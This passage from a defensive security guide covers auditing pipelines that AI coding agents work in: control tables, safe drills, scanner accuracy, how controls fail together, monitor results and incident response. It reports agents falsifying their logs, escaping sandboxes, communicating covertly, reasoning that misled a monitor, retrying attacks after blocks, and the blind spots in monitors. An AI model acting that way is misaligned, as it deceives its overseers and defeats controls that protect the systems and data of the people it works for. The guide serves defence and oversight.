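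Irreversible actions are much rarer. Approving two a month, at ten minutes each, takes four hours a year, and preventing one outage like PocketOS's would justify many years of that work. The company can therefore let an agent start an ordinary release once the code has passed review, provided the gate checks the image, the platform limits the first stage and the team has tested the rollback. Until all three are in place, a person should approve each deployment.

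## Auditing the whole pipeline

The invoice company now depends on about a dozen controls, and a change made months ago could have disabled any of them. Someone who didn't build the controls should audit them twice a year and after any major change to the pipeline. OpenAI concluded from its own incident that checking once isn't enough, because several unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open an unintended gap.

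### The five routes against the controls

Suppose the company has made the changes recommended so far. In the table, "prevented" means the control stops an agent's unreviewed code from reaching a credential or production by that route. "Detected" means the code may get through but the control should alert someone, and "open" means the control does nothing on that route.

| Control | Build and test code | Workflow files | Third-party packages | Artifacts and caches | Deployment scripts | Evidence to ask for |
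|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test job without credentials or internet; no caches in the release job | Prevented until merge | Prevented until merge | Prevented until merge | Prevented for caches | Open | Logs of failed attempts to read a secret and reach an outside address |
| Approved mirror and lockfile check | Open | Open | Prevented | Open | Open | A refused request for an unapproved package |
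| Protected and hidden tests | Detected | Open | Open | Open | Open | The failed job from the latest deliberate fault |
| Approval by named owners; block on agents pushing workflow files | Detected | Prevented | Detected | Open | Detected | A rejected push; approvers and review times for recent changes |
| Signed build record and deployment gate | Open | Prevented | Open | Prevented for images | Open | Refused images, with the reason for each |
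| Nightly rebuild | Open | Open | Open | Detected | Open | The digests of both builds |
| Limited production credentials | Open | Open | Open | Open | Prevented for deletions | A refused deletion |

No single control covers every route, so the auditor should read down the columns. Artifacts and caches are well covered. For build and test code, prevention ends at the merge, and the company then depends on its tests and reviewers. If an agent hides harmful code in an ordinary invoice file and the reviewers miss it, the gate will accept the resulting image. The company can't fully close this gap, but it can record the gap as an accepted risk and name the person responsible for it.

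Most of the evidence in the last column is logs of refused requests, because they show that a control worked on a given day, and a settings page shows only what it is meant to do. The auditor should also work backwards from production by choosing five images that have run on the servers and asking the team for the build record, source commit and approvals for each. The team should be able to produce all of these within an hour.

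The agent must not be able to write to the logs that the auditor reads. METR found that some agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to falsify their records, but according to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use. The invoice company needs the same separation, because an agent may be able to alter a log stored on its own machine.

### Safe drills

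A drill shows whether the controls work together. *GitInject* (2026) presents a framework that tests AI agents in pipelines by running real GitHub workflows in temporary repositories and then checking what changed in them. The paper argues that reading the workflow file isn't enough, because the platform's own rules also affect what happens when it runs. The invoice team can use this approach without staging an attack.

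In the simplest drill, the auditor uses the agent's account to open a pull request that makes a test print an unusual phrase, such as "blue teapot". The phrase should appear only in the test job's log. If it appears in the log of a release, deployment or nightly job, unreviewed code has run in a job with access to a credential. The drill works without reading the credential, and the auditor closes the pull request without merging it. In a variant, the auditor puts the phrase in a workflow file, and GitHub should reject the push.

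To test the gate, the auditor adds a blank text file to a copy of the current image and tries to start the copy through the deploy job without a build record. The copy would be harmless if the gate let it through. The auditor should also submit a properly signed image, because a broken gate that refuses everything would otherwise pass the test.

For the token drill, the auditor creates a token that can only read an empty test folder, confirms that it works, revokes it and tries it again. The first check matters because a token that never worked would also fail after revocation. Some services exchange a token for a temporary credential that may still work after the token is revoked, so the auditor should try one of those credentials too.

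No standard time limits seem to exist for these drills. The limits below are suggestions, based on how quickly the summer's incidents developed.

| Drill | The company passes if | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Marker in a pull request | Only the test job prints the phrase | Check all logs after 24 hours, so that nightly jobs have run |
| Image without a build record | The gate refuses it before it starts, and a signed image still starts | Immediate refusal; an alert within 5 minutes |
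| Revoked token | The token and any credential obtained with it stop working | 5 minutes |
| Practice alert at a weekend | The person on call stops all jobs and agent sessions | 30 minutes |

The weekend drill tests people as well as software. On July 19, OpenAI's responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours after the alert. If the invoice company fails any drill, it should fix the cause and repeat the drill before allowing unattended deployments again.

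Anthropic now asks partners that test its unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. An ordinary software company doesn't need to do this, but an AI developer whose agents work on their own infrastructure probably does.

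### How accurate are workflow scanners?

Scanners can do part of the audit by searching workflow files for known weaknesses. In *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows*, Fares, Gamage and Baudry (2026) ran nine free scanners on 2,722 workflows from large technology companies. They also labelled 54 of the workflows by hand and found 448 weaknesses, 330 of which were unpinned components. The table shows how some of the scanners performed on those 54 workflows.

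| Scanner | What it looked for | Real weaknesses it found | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| zizmor | Seven kinds of weakness, excluding unpinned components | 59% | 23% |
| poutine | The same seven kinds | 11% | 57% |
| scorecard | Excessive permissions, injected commands and risky triggers | 60% | 61% |
| semgrep | Injected commands | 57% | 73% |
| ggshield | Exposed secrets | 25% | 100% |
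| scharf | Unpinned components | 90% | 99% |
| scorecard | Unpinned components | 98% | 89% |

Scanners are good at finding unpinned components, which takes little more than reading a version label. They do much worse on weaknesses that depend on how the parts of a workflow interact. The sample had 71 weaknesses of the seven kinds that zizmor and poutine both cover. At the rates in the table, zizmor found about 42 of them and raised about 140 false alarms, while poutine found about eight and raised six false alarms.

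Fares and colleagues recommend starting with poutine and actionlint, a scanner that mainly catches errors in how a workflow is written, and failing the job if either finds a problem. This suits a check that runs on every pull request, because developers soon ignore a check that is usually wrong. But an auditor who reads the results twice a year can tolerate false alarms and should care more about what the scanner misses, so zizmor or scorecard would be better. Speed hardly matters, since most of the scanners took less than half a second per file and the slowest, semgrep, took about 28 seconds.

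These percentages are rough. The sample contained only three risky triggers and four exposed secrets, and the researchers used mid-2025 versions of the scanners. Smaller companies may also make different mistakes.

Workflows that call AI models need a different kind of scanner. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) introduces TaintAWI, which traces text from outsiders into a model's prompt and the model's answer into later steps. It raised 519 alerts on 13,392 workflows, and the researchers judged 496 of the alerts (95.6%) exploitable. Four other tools each found only 66 to 78 of those 496.

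That comparison favours TaintAWI, because the 496 flaws all came from its own alerts. The researchers also checked 400 alerts that only the other tools had raised and found 13 real flaws, which suggests that TaintAWI missed dozens overall. But the comparison does show a gap in the other tools, whose analysis stopped at the prompt. In 419 of the 496 cases (84%), the danger came from a later script that used the model's answer without checking it. The invoice company's labelling job avoids this by accepting only labels from a fixed list.

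TaintAWI also flagged the issue-labelling workflow in OpenAI's Codex repository, and the maintainers acknowledged the report. It isn't clear whether the attack that Worty and Madder published in November used the same flaw. An auditor should ask whether the team ran a scanner and what it did about each finding.

A scanner that reads only workflow files can't assess the build scripts, tests and deployment scripts that those files call. A clean result therefore covers only part of one column of the audit table.

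### When two controls fail together

The audit table lists more than one control for workflow files. Suppose the block on pushing workflow files and the deployment gate each miss 10% of harmful changes. Out of 1,000 such changes, 100 get past the block. If the gate's failures are unrelated to the block's, the gate misses 10 of those 100, so the two controls together miss 1% of the harmful changes.

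The chance that both controls fail equals the chance that one fails multiplied by the chance that the other fails *given that the first has failed*. If the failures are unrelated, the second number stays at 10%. But suppose one administrator credential can switch off both controls, and all the misses happen because an agent has obtained it. Then the gate fails whenever the block fails, so the second number rises to 100% and the pair misses 10% of harmful changes, the same as either control alone.

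Most real cases fall in between. If the shared credential accounts for a tenth of each control's misses, the two together miss about 1.8%. If it accounts for half, they miss about 5.3%. Even a modest dependence can therefore cancel much of the benefit of a second layer, and a third that uses the same credential would add very little.

OpenAI's workloads shared one credential for the package mirror. The company now wants several independent controls for each security objective, covering prevention, detection and mitigation. Anthropic had fewer safeguards in its July incidents, and has admitted that it relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment.

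At the invoice company, a GitHub administrator could probably change the approval rules, the push block and the list of people who can read deployment secrets. For each control, the auditor should record who can turn it off and with which credential. If one credential can turn off several controls, the auditor should count them as one. The company can put the deployment gate under a cloud account with different administrators, so that a stolen GitHub credential can't disable it.

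The 10% figure also needs evidence. If a control catches 30 harmful test changes in a row, its true miss rate is probably below about 10%, but the tests can't show that it is zero. The team can learn much more from one successful drill of a fixed rule, such as one that rejects unsigned images, since the rule should behave the same way until someone changes it.

### What monitoring would have caught

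After the summer's incidents, both companies ran monitors over the records to see what the monitors would have caught. Anthropic tested some that block actions before they happen and others that read the transcript afterwards. One of the blocking monitors is auto mode, a setting in its coding tool Claude Code that checks each proposed action the user hasn't already allowed.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 (malicious package) | Opus 4.7 (company with a similar name) | Internal model (strangers' machines) |
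|---|---|---|---|
| New blocking monitor for sandbox escapes | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Auto mode | Would have blocked 66% of actions | 55% | 7% |
| After-the-fact monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions | About 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged, but only because the model described the harm |

The new blocking monitor has the best results, but Anthropic built it after the incidents to detect this kind of behaviour, and catching the same incidents again is an easier test than catching a new one. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the monitor interrupts legitimate work, and false alarms can make a monitor unusable. If the invoice company's agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, someone has to deal with 20 false alarms a day.

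Auto mode's misses are informative because its designers didn't build it for these incidents. It did badly on the internal model, perhaps because the session looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode has instructions not to block. If each action had an independent 7% chance of being blocked, auto mode would block at least one of 20 harmful actions about 77% of the time. The real chance could be much lower, because a monitor that misclassifies a session is likely to repeat the mistake.

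Blocking an action also leaves the agent running. In a small number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack after a block, whereas Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. After three blocks in a row, auto mode asks the user what to do. A pipeline running at night has no user to ask, so the company should set the pipeline to end the session and alert the person on call.

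Anthropic also tested the classifiers that stop customers from using its models for hacking. They would have blocked all three incidents, mostly because the instructions openly described a hacking exercise. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of turns. This is good evidence that the classifiers catch hacking exercises, but weaker evidence that they would catch a coding agent that changes a permission to fix a build, since that looks like normal work.

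In a preliminary rerun, OpenAI's automatic reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for either system. An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it, as Mythos 5's did.

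Better monitors would have helped only if the companies had run them and acted on their alerts. OpenAI's reasoning monitors had focused on internal coding rather than research workloads. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

OpenAI received an early alert on June 27 but let the run continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that the agents were communicating or understand why this mattered. Anthropic found a similar weakness in its training process, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms.

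An auditor should select several old alerts and ask who decided what to do about each, how long the decision took and what that person knew at the time. The person on call at the invoice company should be able to stop any job without asking a manager. OpenAI is working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert within a short time. This would be a good default for the invoice company's agent sessions, because they are easy to restart.

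### What to do when a control fails

Suppose the invoice team learns that the date-formatting package steals credentials. The package reviewer approved it nine days ago, and it has been running in production ever since. Removing it from the lockfile won't recover any credentials it has already stolen. *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach* (Trent, 2026), a practical guide for developers, recommends assuming that the attacker has every credential the affected machines could reach. In one campaign, packages stole credentials even when a developer cancelled the installation.

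The team should first stop the jobs, including queued and scheduled ones, and suspend the agent's sessions. It also has to stop the bad code in production by rolling back to the last image built before the package arrived. That image is probably too old for the gate's policy, so two pipeline owners have to approve its exact digest. If no safe image is available, the team may have to take the service offline.

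The team then revokes credentials, using a machine that never installed the package. It starts with credentials that can create other credentials. For example, agents with the stolen signing key for OpenAI's mirror could have replaced any administrator token that responders deleted. At the invoice company, the team also revokes every credential the production servers could use, such as the database password. After replacing each credential, the team checks that the old one no longer works.

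One person can revoke the tokens while another preserves the logs. If only one person is available, they should usually revoke the tokens first, because a thief can use a stolen token long after the jobs have stopped. But the logs and a copy of the affected disks must be saved before anyone wipes a machine. GitHub's hosted runners disappear after each job, so the company has to arrange in advance for their logs to be sent elsewhere.

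Next, the team rebuilds from trusted sources. Trent notes that some malicious packages leave behind altered programs or new login keys, so the team replaces affected machines instead of trying to clean them. It removes the package from the code and the mirror, then builds a new image on a fresh machine with empty caches. OpenAI similarly rebuilt the whole compromised cluster, including its database and storage.

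Finally, the team finds out what it deployed. The build records identify the source commit for each image, and the lockfile in that commit shows whether the image contained the package. The gate's log shows where and when each image ran. The team then searches the cloud provider's logs from all nine days for new accounts or permissions, bulk downloads, and unusual reads of stored secrets. If customer data may have left the company, the search also helps determine whom to notify.

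Before restarting the jobs, the invoice team should repeat all the drills and try to reach a harmless outside address from each rebuilt machine, both directly and through every shared service that machine can use. Closing the known route isn't enough, since OpenAI's agents soon found another way out through the rebuilt mirror.
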